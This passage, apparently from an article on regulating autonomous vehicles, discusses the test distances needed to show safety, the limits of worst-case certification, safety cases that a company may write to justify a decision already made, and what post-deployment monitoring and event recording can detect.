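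The earlier calculation with a doubt of 1% required 19 million miles, which this fleet drives in five weeks. It assumed a record without deaths, so it does not apply directly to Waymo, but it indicates the scale. A developer who issued a release every month would not reach this distance before the next release was ready. Approval therefore has to depend mainly on simulation, track tests and arguments about what has changed, and driving on public roads serves to check the decision afterwards.

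### How far certification is worst-case

Some of these requirements are worst-case statements in the strict sense. For example, "Avoid a collision with a leading vehicle that brakes fully" applies to every such situation, regardless of how often it occurs. But the authority checks this requirement with a limited number of track tests and simulations and by examining the manufacturer's safety concept, without demanding a proof.

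A proof would still be useful evidence. The following-distance rule in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety covers almost exactly this requirement, as long as its assumptions hold. A safety case can use the proof for the planning software, test results for perception, and traffic data together with IEEE 2846 for the assumptions about other road users.

The standards also require engineers to look for even very rare hazards, which is another form of worst-case thinking. But engineers could have documented every step of a careful process and still built the car that dragged a woman in San Francisco, if they had not considered that a person might be trapped under it.

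Certification of this kind is therefore stricter than a test of average performance but weaker than a guarantee. Nobody has shown that the list of hazards is complete, as a worst-case guarantee would require, and covering the listed hazards does not establish a low crash rate, which is what statistical testing measures. The European regulation reflects both limitations by requiring a list of scenarios and a measure of the remaining risk.

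### When the decision comes first

A more serious objection is that a company may decide to launch a car and then write the safety case to justify it. The people who write it work for the company, choose the evidence and know which conclusion their managers want. Under the European rules, they also choose the acceptance criteria.

The calculation still depends on the assessor's judgment. In the example of Zhao and colleagues, an assessor who is 90% sure beforehand requires 69 million miles of testing, while one who is 95% sure requires none. Few people could explain why their confidence is 90% and not 95%. Someone who wants to skip the test only has to raise it by five percentage points, and the result will look rigorous because it comes from a formula.

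Defenders of safety cases reply that a written argument at least gives outsiders specific claims to challenge. A verbal assurance that the car is safe would not mention the 95%, whereas a reviewer of a safety case can ask where that figure came from and recalculate the distance with 80%. Assurance 2.0, the approach Salako and Muhammad recommend as a framework for their results, requires every argument to deal explicitly with the reasons it might be wrong. This scrutiny works only if the reviewers are independent and have access to the underlying data. The European authorities may test any requirement themselves, and the UN rules require an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety.

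Monitoring cars on the road can expose a bad safety argument that reviewers missed, provided the error is large enough. If 1,500 cars drive 12 hours a day at the indicative European death rate, the expected number of deaths is 0.7 a year. If the true rate is ten times higher, there will almost certainly be a death in the first year. If it is only twice as high, there is a 27% chance that nobody will die that year, and even one or two deaths would be weak evidence of the higher rate.

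Monitoring is more effective for common faults, but only if the cars record the events that reveal them. The European regulation requires cars to store collisions, emergency manoeuvres, safe stops and system failures, each with the software version that was running. This would make it possible to separate results by release instead of averaging across many. But a car can drive past a stopped school bus without causing any of these events, as Waymo's did, so the fault need not be recorded.
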